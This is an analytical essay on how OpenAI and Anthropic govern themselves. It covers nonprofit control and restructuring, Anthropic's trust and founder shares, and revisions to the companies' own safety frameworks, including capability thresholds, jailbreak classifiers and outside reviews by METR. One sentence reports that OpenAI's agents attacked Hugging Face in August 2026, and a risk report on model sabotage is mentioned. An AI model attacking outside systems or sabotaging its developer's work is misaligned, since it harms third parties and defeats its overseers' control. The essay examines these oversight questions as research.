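Microsoft had so much influence over OpenAI in November 2023 because OpenAI had needed more money than donors would give. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, added a for-profit arm with a cap on investors' profits in 2019, and removed the cap in 2025. Anthropic took investors' money from the start, and in 2023 it created a trust to choose some, and eventually most, of its directors. Both companies still have a body meant to protect the mission, but outsiders have seen little of how these bodies use their powers.

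### What counts as mission drift

Charities that run businesses faced this problem long before AI companies did. *The governance of social enterprises* (Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair, 2014) describes two difficulties for organisations that pursue a social mission by selling things. They must answer for both social and financial results, and they must answer to several groups, such as investors and the people they are supposed to help. Investors can refuse to put in more money, while the people the organisation is supposed to help often have nothing to withhold. Ebrahim and colleagues look mainly to the board to keep the social and financial goals aligned.

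They also distinguish between organisations that keep their business separate from their mission and those that combine the two. A museum that runs a gift shop to pay for its exhibitions keeps them separate, and its trustees can see if the shop starts to take over the galleries. Anthropic combines them, because it says it serves humanity by developing the models it sells. Releasing a new model might serve safety, revenue or both, which makes drift from the mission much harder to spot.

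Mission drift usually means a growing gap between what an organisation does and its stated purpose. Grimes, Williams and Zhao, in *Anchors Aweigh* (2019), define it instead as a gap that outsiders perceive between an organisation's actions and its image. They argue that drift is not always harmful, since an organisation may have to act in ways that don't fit its image in order to adapt. It can then close the gap by changing its behaviour or what people expect of it. Facebook, for example, responded to criticism over privacy partly by announcing a new mission statement.

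This definition is more useful for studying reputations than for studying safety. Outsiders perceive no drift if a company skips a test and nobody notices, but they may perceive a lot of drift if it delays a popular product for a good reason that it can't explain in public.

A reply, *Anchors Aweigh?* (Varendh-Mansson, Wry and Szafarz, 2020), objected that nobody can identify drift without first defining the mission. Most organisations have several goals, and where these are closely combined there is no clear standard to judge by. A nanotechnology start-up that does more basic research, for example, might be neglecting its products or investing in better ones. The paper also points out that researchers had usually reserved "drift" for slow, unintended change that people recognise only afterwards. OpenAI's restructurings were deliberate, so on that usage they were changes of strategy, though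 nobody may have planned their combined effect.

One of their examples closely resembles the argument about AI. Muhammad Yunus, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for lending to the poor, accused other small lenders of drift when they became profit-making companies. The criticism faded after the lenders argued that they needed public capital to reach enough poor people. That may well have been true, but the same argument would have suited a lender that mostly wanted profits.

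Varendh-Mansson and colleagues expect an organisation to keep several goals only if each goal has people who value it. In *Getting Down to Business*, Curran and Ozcan (2024) studied who those people are by using interviews and archives to compare 18 British charities. The charities had lost grants and donations and were considering "social finance", loans for which the borrower has to show a measured social benefit. Chief executives tended to see the loans as an opportunity only if they had experience of both charity and business.

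Surprisingly, trustees with business careers often opposed such loans, even though they understood them well. They thought a charity's trustee should be cautious and set commercial thinking aside. Some executives overcame this opposition by redefining the trustees' role to include commercial judgement. Where the role changed enough, the charity became more commercial even if it never took out a loan.

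Curran and Ozcan studied how leaders made charities more commercial, not whether the people the charities served were better off. Eighteen cases also can't show how common the pattern is. But their finding suggests that how directors see their job can matter more than their background, so a former banker may protect a mission well if clearly told to. The commercial side also does not always win. They cite a study of an Italian hospital where established staff opposed new commercial practices and eventually shut them down.

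### From charity to public benefit corporation

OpenAI's founders were discussing a for-profit company by 2017. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that they had realised they would need billions of dollars a year for computing power, and that Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive. Altman testified that Musk pushed for a controlling stake or a merger with Tesla, and wanted control to pass to his children after his death, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*.

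Both accounts come from Musk's opponents in court, but a September 2017 email supports part of them. In it, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They also asked Altman why the CEO title mattered so much to him. The founders seem to have disagreed more about who would control a for-profit OpenAI than about whether to create one. Musk left the board in 2018.

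The following year OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control and capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive up to 100 times their money, and anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026). That is about 340 times the $38 million Musk had donated.

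In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of its for-profit subsidiary, which would become a public benefit corporation run by its own directors. The nonprofit would receive shares in the new corporation and spend the proceeds on charitable work in areas such as health and education. OpenAI said that investors providing so much capital needed ordinary shares and "less structural bespokeness". Investors also had leverage, because SoftBank could cut the funding round it led in March 2025 from as much as $40 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

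OpenAI reversed part of the plan in May 2025 and said the nonprofit would stay in control. It attributed the decision to conversations with civic leaders and with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. Attorneys general can sue to protect a charity's assets, and a group that included former OpenAI employees had publicly urged these two to block the plan. Outside pressure is the best explanation for the reversal, since Altman was still chief executive and OpenAI did not cite any new finding about its models.

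OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26% in the company, then worth roughly $130 billion. Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also received a warrant, which gives it the right to more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

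| Arrangement | Investors' profits | Who controls the business |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 to 2019 | None, as OpenAI had only donors | The nonprofit's board |
| 2019 to 2025 | Capped | The nonprofit's board |
| Plan of December 2024 | No cap | Directors whom the nonprofit would no longer control |
| Since October 2025 | No cap | Directors whom the Foundation appoints and can remove |

Whether the nonprofit got a good price for giving up the caps depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose that under the caps, the first $300 billion of profit would have gone to investors and staff and the rest to the nonprofit. If OpenAI pays out $300 billion, the nonprofit gets $78 billion from a 26% share, whereas it would have received nothing under the caps. If OpenAI pays out $5 trillion, the nonprofit gets $1.3 trillion instead of $4.7 trillion. The nonprofit gets the same amount under either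 arrangement if OpenAI pays out about $405 billion. This simplified example uses invented figures and leaves out the warrant and any later sale of shares.

The Foundation therefore gave up most of its claim on the profits from extreme success in exchange for a larger share of the profits from moderate success. The caps existed largely for the extreme case, in which one company's AI produces a large part of the world's wealth.

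### What the attorneys general required

The attorneys general let the restructuring go ahead on conditions. On safety and security questions, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is stricter than the balancing that benefit-corporation law ordinarily requires. The chair of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may observe the company's board meetings but may not sit on the board. OpenAI must also tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

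This rule works only if the directors recognise a question as one of safety. They might treat a launch date as a commercial matter, although it determines how much time the testers have. The Foundation also had little independence at first, because every member of its board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Those directors would have to dismiss themselves. The attorneys general gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors, including Kolter, who were not on the company's board.

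### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk asked a federal court in Oakland to undo the restructuring, remove Altman and Brockman, and award OpenAI's nonprofit up to $134 billion in damages. He claimed that his donations had created a charitable trust, which is a legal duty to use the money for a stated public purpose, and that OpenAI had broken it by becoming a profit-making business.

His lawyer, Steven Molo, argued that the Foundation controlled the company only in name. According to Bloomberg's report of the closing arguments, Molo said the Foundation had hired its first employees a month before the trial and mainly made grants. He responded to the argument that the Foundation had become very rich by saying that leaving $100 million in a bank does not excuse someone who robs it of $1 million.

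OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, said no evidence showed that Musk had attached conditions to his donations or that OpenAI's leaders had promised to remain a nonprofit. She added that he had joined many discussions about creating a for-profit arm. This weakens Musk as a witness for the nonprofit form, but it doesn't answer Molo's point about the Foundation, which could be right even if Musk was a hypocrite.

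A jury rejected Musk's case against OpenAI in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). It found that he had sued too late, though its verdict was advisory and the final decision was the judge's. The verdict therefore leaves open whether a charity that develops AI may turn its work into a business. But it suggests that anyone who wants to challenge such a change should do so quickly. Musk sued in 2024 over a change that began in 2019 and got nothing, while the attorneys general objected before the 2025 restructuring was complete and got better terms.

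### How Anthropic's Trust gained its seats

Anthropic tried to protect its mission before it needed the largest sums. It was already a public benefit corporation when it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the Trust's special shares let it elect a gradually increasing number of directors. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the increases depended on time and on how much money Anthropic had raised, so raising more capital would give the Trust more power.

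The Trust was slow to gain a majority on Anthropic's board and soon lost it. Anthropic announced the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, on 14 April 2026. According to the list of directors that loops compiled, this gave the Trust's choices four of the seven seats. One of the four resigned in May, ending the majority after less than seven weeks. Even if the trustees acted in good faith, this is a problem, because a body whose main power is to appoint directors had left itself without a majority for months while the company prepared to sell shares to the public.

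The Trust has five seats, one of them vacant at the time of the listing, and its trustees serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*, citing the final prospectus). They must tell a committee of Anthropic's board before appointing a new trustee. The four trustees are Neil Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

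None of the four trustees became known for work in AI safety, and Mowshowitz describes the Trust as "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Curran and Ozcan's research suggests that people from other fields can still defend a mission if they see that as their job. But the trustees would have to rely on others to tell them whether a technical safety argument is sound, and much of that advice is likely to come from Anthropic.

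Outsiders also know too little about who can change the Trust. When Anthropic introduced the Trust, it said a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The company's charter contained no such mechanism in October 2026, according to loops, who presumed the mechanism was in the unpublished trust agreement. A separate voting agreement, also unpublished then, might have limited whom the Trust could appoint.

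### What the listing changed

Anthropic's founders had no extra votes before the listing. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the new share was meant to help insulate them from pressure by outside shareholders. Anthropic's explanation is that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as quoted in *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), Ya Libnan's reprint of a Reuters story.

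Lichtenberg reports that the seven founders together own roughly a tenth of the company, about 240 million ordinary shares each, and that each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. Their special share still gives them 50.1% of the general vote, however many shares they give away or Anthropic issues. If most of the founders can't agree on how to use it, its votes follow those of the ordinary shareholders. The special share lapses once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of the founders in it for 90 days.

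The founders' share left the Trust with its four board seats, but Zinner notes that one of them requires additional approval. If someone outside the Trust can refuse that approval, the Trust can fill only three seats on its own, one short of a majority.

Anthropic also says in the filing that the Trust's trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Apart from their say over certain risk reports, they can only choose directors and give advice, so a trustee who thought a model too dangerous would usually have to persuade the directors or replace them.

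Investors accepted very little power for their money. Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, including the extra shares its banks had an option to buy, and raised another $26 billion from seven technology companies (Anthropic, 2026). Those seven received shares without a general vote, as did Amazon and Google for their earlier investments, although they own 14.6% and 13.4% of the company. Zinner adds that suppliers have contracts governing when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it misses a payment. These contracts could give suppliers influence without votes, but Zinner found no evidence that any supplier had used them that way.

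The listing made it easier for shareholders to sue if they think the directors have neglected the company's public purpose. In a private benefit corporation, Delaware law requires them to own 2% of the shares, which would have cost about $19 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. In a listed one, they need only $2 million worth, or about 24,000 shares at the offer price. Winning would still be hard, because the law protects directors who made an informed decision, had no personal interest in it and chose something a sensible person could approve. People who own no shares cannot sue on this ground.

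### Is the money worth the concessions?

Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI. Anthropic's leaders also make the broader argument that a company has to build leading models to study their dangers, set an example for rivals and be heard by governments. On this view, a charity that can't afford the computers would keep its principles but have little effect on the technology. The gap between Musk's $38 million and Microsoft's $13 billion strongly supports this argument.

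But OpenAI's history counts against the strongest version of this argument. The company suggested in December 2024 that investors required a more conventional structure, and its proposal would have ended the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit kept control, and SoftBank still completed its investment at the end of 2025. Investors put more than $100 billion into Anthropic with little or no say over the board. When investors are this eager, a company probably has more room to protect its mission than its managers claim, although that room may shrink when money is harder to find.

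The argument also has no natural stopping point, because if staying at the frontier justifies one concession, it can justify the next. Anthropic kept about $117 billion from its share sale after costs, which covers about 13% of its roughly $900 billion in commitments, mostly for computing power. Defenders of these companies would be more convincing if they named in advance a concession they would refuse. The clearest case of a company giving up a change it had announced is OpenAI's in May 2025, which came after public officials pressed it to do so.

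Critics see a series of loosened constraints. OpenAI let investors earn a capped profit, then removed the cap and also tried to end the nonprofit's control. Anthropic promised that financially disinterested trustees would choose most of its board, then gave lasting power to seven founders who each own shares worth about $20 billion at the offer price. A company can also drop its benefit-corporation status, as xAI did. Delaware law allows this with the approval of the board and a majority of the votes, unless the company's charter requires more.

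That account is right about profit but oversimplifies control. In 2025, OpenAI's directors became bound to ignore shareholders' interests on safety questions, and the attorneys general gained a right to advance notice. Anthropic's founders could use their votes to protect an expensive safety decision from angry shareholders, or to protect themselves from challenge by anyone else, so Anthropic's safety depends more on their judgement.

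### Powers used and powers untested

| Legal power | Who holds it | Publicly known use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dismiss OpenAI's chief executive | The nonprofit's board until 2025, now the company's board | Used in November 2023 and reversed within days |
| Challenge a restructuring of OpenAI's charity | Attorneys general of Delaware and California | Used in negotiations, which changed the terms in 2025 |
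| Sue over the use of donations to OpenAI | Musk claimed it as a donor | Used; the jury found the claim too late |
| Remove directors of OpenAI's public benefit corporation | The OpenAI Foundation | None |
| Halt a release that OpenAI's own thresholds allow | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee | None |
| Elect directors of Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Used for several appointments |
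| Remove a director of Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None |
| Outvote Anthropic's other shareholders | The founders | None; the power dates from November 2026 |

The Trust is not publicly known to have opposed Anthropic's management. That could mean that the two have agreed, that management drops plans it expects the Trust to dislike, or that the trustees defer to the founders. An outsider can't tell which. Minutes showing that a plan changed after the trustees objected would help, as would the appointment of a director the founders did not want.

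The Trust would face a serious test if the directors it chose tried to dismiss Dario Amodei. With all four of the Trust's seats filled, those directors would have enough votes to do so, as OpenAI's four directors did when they dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. OpenAI's employees had no legal right to reverse that decision, so they had to threaten to leave. If Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing correctly, Anthropic's founders and employees could overrule the Trust by voting together.

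## Do written safety commitments bind the companies that wrote them?

A safety framework is supposed to settle in advance what happens to a dangerous model, whoever the directors and trustees choose to run the company. But the companies wrote these frameworks themselves and can rewrite them. Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026. By an insider's account, the policy got staff to build safeguards that they would not otherwise have built. It did not commit the company to stopping. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to hold back dangerous models. Less than nine months later, it announced that it had met a threshold very similar to one that could have forced a pause.

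### Rules for show and rules for use

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that many organisations adopt formal rules that bear little relation to their daily work because regulators, customers and professional bodies expect them. Having the rules brings support, whether or not they help anyone do the job. When the rules get in the way of the job, managers keep the two apart, a practice called decoupling, by not inspecting the work too closely and trusting staff to do it sensibly.

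In a 2001 study, James Westphal and Edward Zajac found that some US companies that announced plans to buy back their own shares never did so. This was more likely where the chief executive had more power over the board.

Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), added a different kind of decoupling, in which staff follow a rule faithfully but the rule does little to achieve its purpose. They expected this kind to spread, because outside monitoring makes a rule harder to ignore but does not make it more effective. An AI company could run every test in its framework and still miss a danger because the tests can't detect it.

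The opposite hypothesis is that a written rule gives its supporters inside the company something to appeal to. An engineer who wants to delay a product for a safeguard has a stronger case if the company has publicly promised that safeguard than if the case rests on personal opinion. Supporters can later use even a rule adopted for show in this way. In 2010 Tim Hallett described an American elementary school whose accountability policies had existed mostly on paper until a new principal enforced them, to the dismay of teachers who were used to running their own classrooms.

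The two hypotheses' predictions differ most when a rule gets in the way of something the company wants to do. If decoupling is right, people will ignore, reinterpret or change the rule. If the other hypothesis is right, somebody will cite the rule and the company will change what it does.

### Anthropic's policy up to 2025

Anthropic later summarised the first version of the policy, from September 2023, as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. The policy grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Models of the time needed ASL-2 safeguards. A model that could, for instance, significantly help someone make a biological weapon would need ASL-3, which meant stronger protection against misuse and theft of the model's weights.

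A year later, Anthropic checked its own compliance and listed four shortfalls in its public log of changes. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. It had replaced some test tasks without updating the policy. Some tests left out basic ways of drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it try many times and keeping the best answer. In one area, the tests were not designed to show the safety margin the policy required.

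Anthropic thought that none of this had made its models more dangerous. In version 2.0, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushing makes tests worse. That argument is reasonable, but the change also loosened the rule towards what the company was already doing. On the other hand, Anthropic disclosed a three-day delay that no outsider could have seen, which a company that kept its rules only for show would have had little reason to do.

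Version 2.1, in March 2025, added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state's weapons programme. It also split the threshold for automated AI research into AI R&D-4, for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, and AI R&D-5, for one that could dramatically speed up AI progress.

The revision of 14 May 2025, version 2.2, changed only a footnote. The ASL-3 security standard had not required protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The revision extended that exclusion to all sophisticated insiders, so Anthropic no longer had to be able to stop a skilled employee from stealing a model. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4. It activated ASL-3 for the first time with that release because it could no longer make a good enough case that the model's weapons risk was low.

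Holden Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic full-time that January to work on the policy, later wrote that staff had disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought it covered even technically skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Anthropic called the change minor. It may have been an honest clarification of a vague rule, but the company could not have met the standard that month as some of its staff understood it.

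Karnofsky's account of the other half of ASL-3, protection against misuse, is the best evidence that a written rule can change what a company does. Anthropic wanted to stop people from jailbreaking its models, or getting around their refusals, to get help with chemical and biological weapons. Its researchers built classifiers, programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs, and Karnofsky wrote that they prioritized this work largely because of the policy.

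Engineers had to fit the classifiers into the company's products and keep them cheap. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and persuade the companies that resell Claude to apply the same rules. These people had different managers and priorities, and did not all agree about the danger. The policy set out what the company had publicly promised, and the Responsible Scaling Officer could raise those promises with each team. When someone proposed weakening a safeguard, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in the next update of its public report.

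Karnofsky worked on the policy and had reason to think it mattered, but he probably wasn't trying to flatter it. He wrote that he was unsure whether the protection was worth the effort, and he called the policy's effect on security mixed. Staff had concentrated on a few impressive measures, such as limits on how fast data could leave the company's systems, perhaps at the expense of duller ones.

### Why Anthropic dropped the promise to pause

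The next level of safeguards, ASL-4, was much harder to reach. People generally understood it to mean protecting model weights from state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of crossing the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to reach that level of security in time unless the company paused development, possibly for years, or restricted its models so heavily that the effect was similar.

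A test result could therefore have been ruinous for Anthropic. If it had declared that a model had reached AI R&D-5, or the weapons threshold for state programmes, its own policy would have required it to pause or slow down while rivals carried on. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He did not think the company had made unreasonable calls, but wished it did not face that pressure.

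The pressure affected the measurement that would have triggered the rule, which neither hypothesis quite predicts. Staff were not ignoring the rule, but they were not about to follow it regardless of the consequences either. Evidence near a threshold is usually ambiguous, so evaluators who know that "yes" means a pause and "no" means business as usual can lean towards "no" without anyone lying.

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the lower research threshold, AI R&D-4. It said that ruling out the threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgement than it would like. Reaching the threshold would have required Anthropic to make a written case that the model was unlikely to sabotage the company's work. Anthropic published a report on sabotage risk anyway, so it did much of what the rule required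 without conceding that the rule applied.

Two weeks later Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Version 3.0 no longer committed the company to hold a model back until safeguards were ready. It presented the safeguards Anthropic thought necessary for powerful AI as recommendations for the entire industry. Anthropic itself promised to publish Risk Reports on all its models, with outside review of some of them, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals it believed it could reach.

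GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, describes two reasons Anthropic gave for changing its rules. The first is Anthropic's usual argument against pausing alone, to which it added that falling behind would leave it unable to do safety research. The second is that the old rules gave it an incentive not to declare that a threshold had been crossed, which could have misled the public about the risk.

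Karnofsky added that the evidence would probably stay inconclusive for a long time. Nine months after activating ASL-3, and despite a well-funded randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the weapons risk was high. He expected that if it had paused development on such evidence, others would have thought it was raising a false alarm. He also pointed out that the policy had always let the company revise its commitments if rivals did not make similar ones.

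Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, described the change as abandoning many commitments, including one not to proceed when that would be dangerous. Other critics recalled Anthropic employees telling them that the policy bound the company, and said that people had made career decisions based on that belief. Karnofsky accepted that the policy had been easy to read as a promise to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

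In a second post on the new version, Mowshowitz also relayed the forecaster Peter Wildeford's view that if Anthropic does not follow the rules it recommends to everyone, at least while it is in the lead, its experiment in governing itself has largely failed.

The critics are right that this was much more than an update, because "if a model can do X, we stop until we have Y" is a different kind of rule from "we will publish our assessment of X". Their argument is weaker if they assume that the old rule would have worked. Karnofsky did not believe that such a policy would lead any frontier company to pause or slow down significantly on its own. If he was right, the old promise would have failed when it was needed, and until then it would have distorted the tests. He is not neutral, since he is married to Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei. But his description of the pressure on evaluators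 reflects badly on his own employer, which makes it more believable.

The Roadmap offers some evidence that achievable goals get done. In February Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that would find jailbreaks at least as well as everyone in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find them. It was moderately confident of succeeding by January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it completed the goal in October 2026, after comparing its automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. This is weaker evidence than an outsider's check would be, because Anthropic picked the goal and judged the result itself.

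### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published its framework as a trial version in December 2023. Under the framework, OpenAI rated each model from low to critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the ability to act autonomously. OpenAI could release a model only if its rating with safeguards in place was medium or below, and could continue developing it only if that rating was high or below.

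The April 2025 version kept two levels, High and Critical. A model with High capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of risks, choosing to handle it through its rules for users and for model behaviour. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, objected that OpenAI had also narrowed its promise to test fine-tuned models (those given extra training for a particular use) and left this out of its list of changes.

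The new version also allowed OpenAI to lower its own safeguards if a rival released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm what the rival had done, conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival.

The rationale for the clause is that a strict safeguard at OpenAI prevents little harm if an attacker can already get the same help elsewhere. But each company's release also becomes part of the baseline by which the next company judges its own. If one company cuts its layers of protection from ten to two, a second can cut to three and still call itself more careful. OpenAI must announce any change it makes under the clause, which is valuable mainly because it lets outsiders see whether OpenAI uses it.

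OpenAI released its o3 model the day after publishing the new framework, and judged it below High in every area. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution, although it had no definitive proof that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. It launched the product with the safeguards the framework required. As with ASL-3 at Anthropic, the company followed its rule when the burden of doing so was manageable.

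The next changes came under pressure from the law and from accidents. OpenAI wrote a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements. In August 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Axios reported that the company would rewrite its safety rules. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases, which are written, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It now also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

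Under a capability threshold, a company can go ahead unless its tests find a danger. A safety case shifts the burden of proof by requiring someone to argue that the model is safe. At OpenAI, the company's own staff still write these arguments. Safety cases should help with dangers that nobody knows how to test for, provided that the people who judge the arguments are willing to reject them.

### When did each rule change?

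The table shows how close the old rule was to applying when the companies made each of their main revisions. A change made when the rule was close to applying suggests that the rule did not bind the company.

| Revision | Main change | Company's reason | How near was the old rule to applying? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Tests every six months, not three | Rushed tests are worse | Anthropic had just missed a deadline by three days |
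| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards may be lowered if a rival lacks them | Rivals may raise the risk for everyone | Three months before OpenAI first treated a model as High |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Security standard excludes sophisticated insiders | A minor revision | Eight days |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No promise to hold models back | A lone pause would not help, and the rule distorted testing | Anthropic thought it might apply within two years |
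| Anthropic, April 2026 | "Doubling" refers to AI progress, not researchers' productivity | Readers found the wording unclear | Seven months before Anthropic declared the threshold met |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Safety cases and more reviews | Stronger models need closer control | The change added requirements, after incidents |

A late change can still be an honest correction, and the evidence that version 3.0 was one is fairly good. Karnofsky had pushed for it for about a year, and Anthropic had published its assessment of Opus 4.6 under the old rule two weeks before the change. He also explained the timing openly, saying that a change on principle would set a better example than one at the last possible moment, which he thought might come soon. The May 2025 footnote changed much less, but the evidence that it was an honest correction is weaker, because there is no public sign that anyone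 had proposed it before ASL-3 was imminent.

Some revisions loosened commitments, but version 3.2, in April 2026, added oversight by letting Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Companies can also drop a promise without replacing it, as Google did with its pledge on weapons in 2025. Both companies tended to add procedures, such as reports and reviews, and to remove or qualify promises about what they would not do.

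### What outside scores measure

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who is responsible for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Almost none of the companies set a numerical limit on the risk they would accept or specified the capabilities at which they would pause development.

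SaferAI, the nonprofit behind the study, had released ratings in July 2025 that put Anthropic at 35%, OpenAI at 33%, Meta at 22%, Google DeepMind at 20% and xAI at 18%. The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is too small to mean much. The scores describe the 2025 frameworks, and Anthropic's later version would probably lose points for dropping the promise to pause and gain some for outside review.

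These scores rate written rules, so they cannot show whether a company follows them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring conduct by comparing 16 companies' public behaviour with promises they had made to the US government in 2023. OpenAI scored highest overall, at 83%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the companies scored zero. That looks like decoupling, but the study could count only what companies disclosed, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security measures.

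### Has AI doubled the speed of Anthropic's research?

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the best example of how a rule works in practice, because in 2026 outsiders with access to the company's private data checked its judgement.

The part of the threshold at issue was AI progress at double the normal rate, which is much harder to reach than doubling what researchers get done. In the earlier example, computing power and algorithms each tripled in a normal year, so double speed meant 81-fold growth. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to improve 27-fold (81 ÷ 3), which is three normal years' progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that algorithms would have to improve roughly two to three times as fast as normal.

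Algorithmic progress depends on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress is proportional to √(labour × computing power). Tripling the pace of progress with the same computers then takes 3² = 9 times the labour. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, puts the figure at about ten times, because easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times.

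So if "doubling" had meant the productivity of researchers, the company would have reached the threshold with far less help from AI. The April 2026 clarification ruled out that reading. Anthropic also changed the benchmark. In February, it compared progress with the pace from 2018 to 2024. By July, it compared progress partly with the fastest sustained progress it had seen without much help from AI, which is a harder standard to meet if progress from 2018 to 2024 was uneven.

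METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, had already reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report and concluded that the evidence did not support the claim that this risk was very low. Anthropic had relied on a small, crudely worded survey of its own staff and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that had appeared since. This is close to Bromley and Powell's second kind of decoupling, in which a company produces the document that its rule requires but the document does not achieve its purpose.

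The public version of the August report said AI was speeding up Anthropic's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts this with the private version, which METR was allowed to read and in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said a factor above 2 seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

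METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not. The public sentence was therefore defensible, but it left out how close the call was. That omission is awkward for Karnofsky's argument, since he had expected more candid reports once crossing a threshold no longer carried a heavy penalty. Anthropic may have had other reasons for saying less, such as keeping its progress from rivals.

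METR also spent 11 weeks on a wider investigation, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

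Evidence available outside the company would not have settled the question. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at the old rate. The unreleased models made that argument untenable. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic used its right to redact to remove most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Readers therefore have to take much of the case on trust, but they can rely on METR's word and not only Anthropic's.

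Anthropic's own position changed within days, as Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traced through three versions of its filing for investors.

| Date in 2026 | Statement |
| --- | --- |
| 26 October | Anthropic warns that it may notice a significant acceleration only after it has happened |
| 2 November | It adds that this has happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
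| 5 November | METR publishes its two reports |
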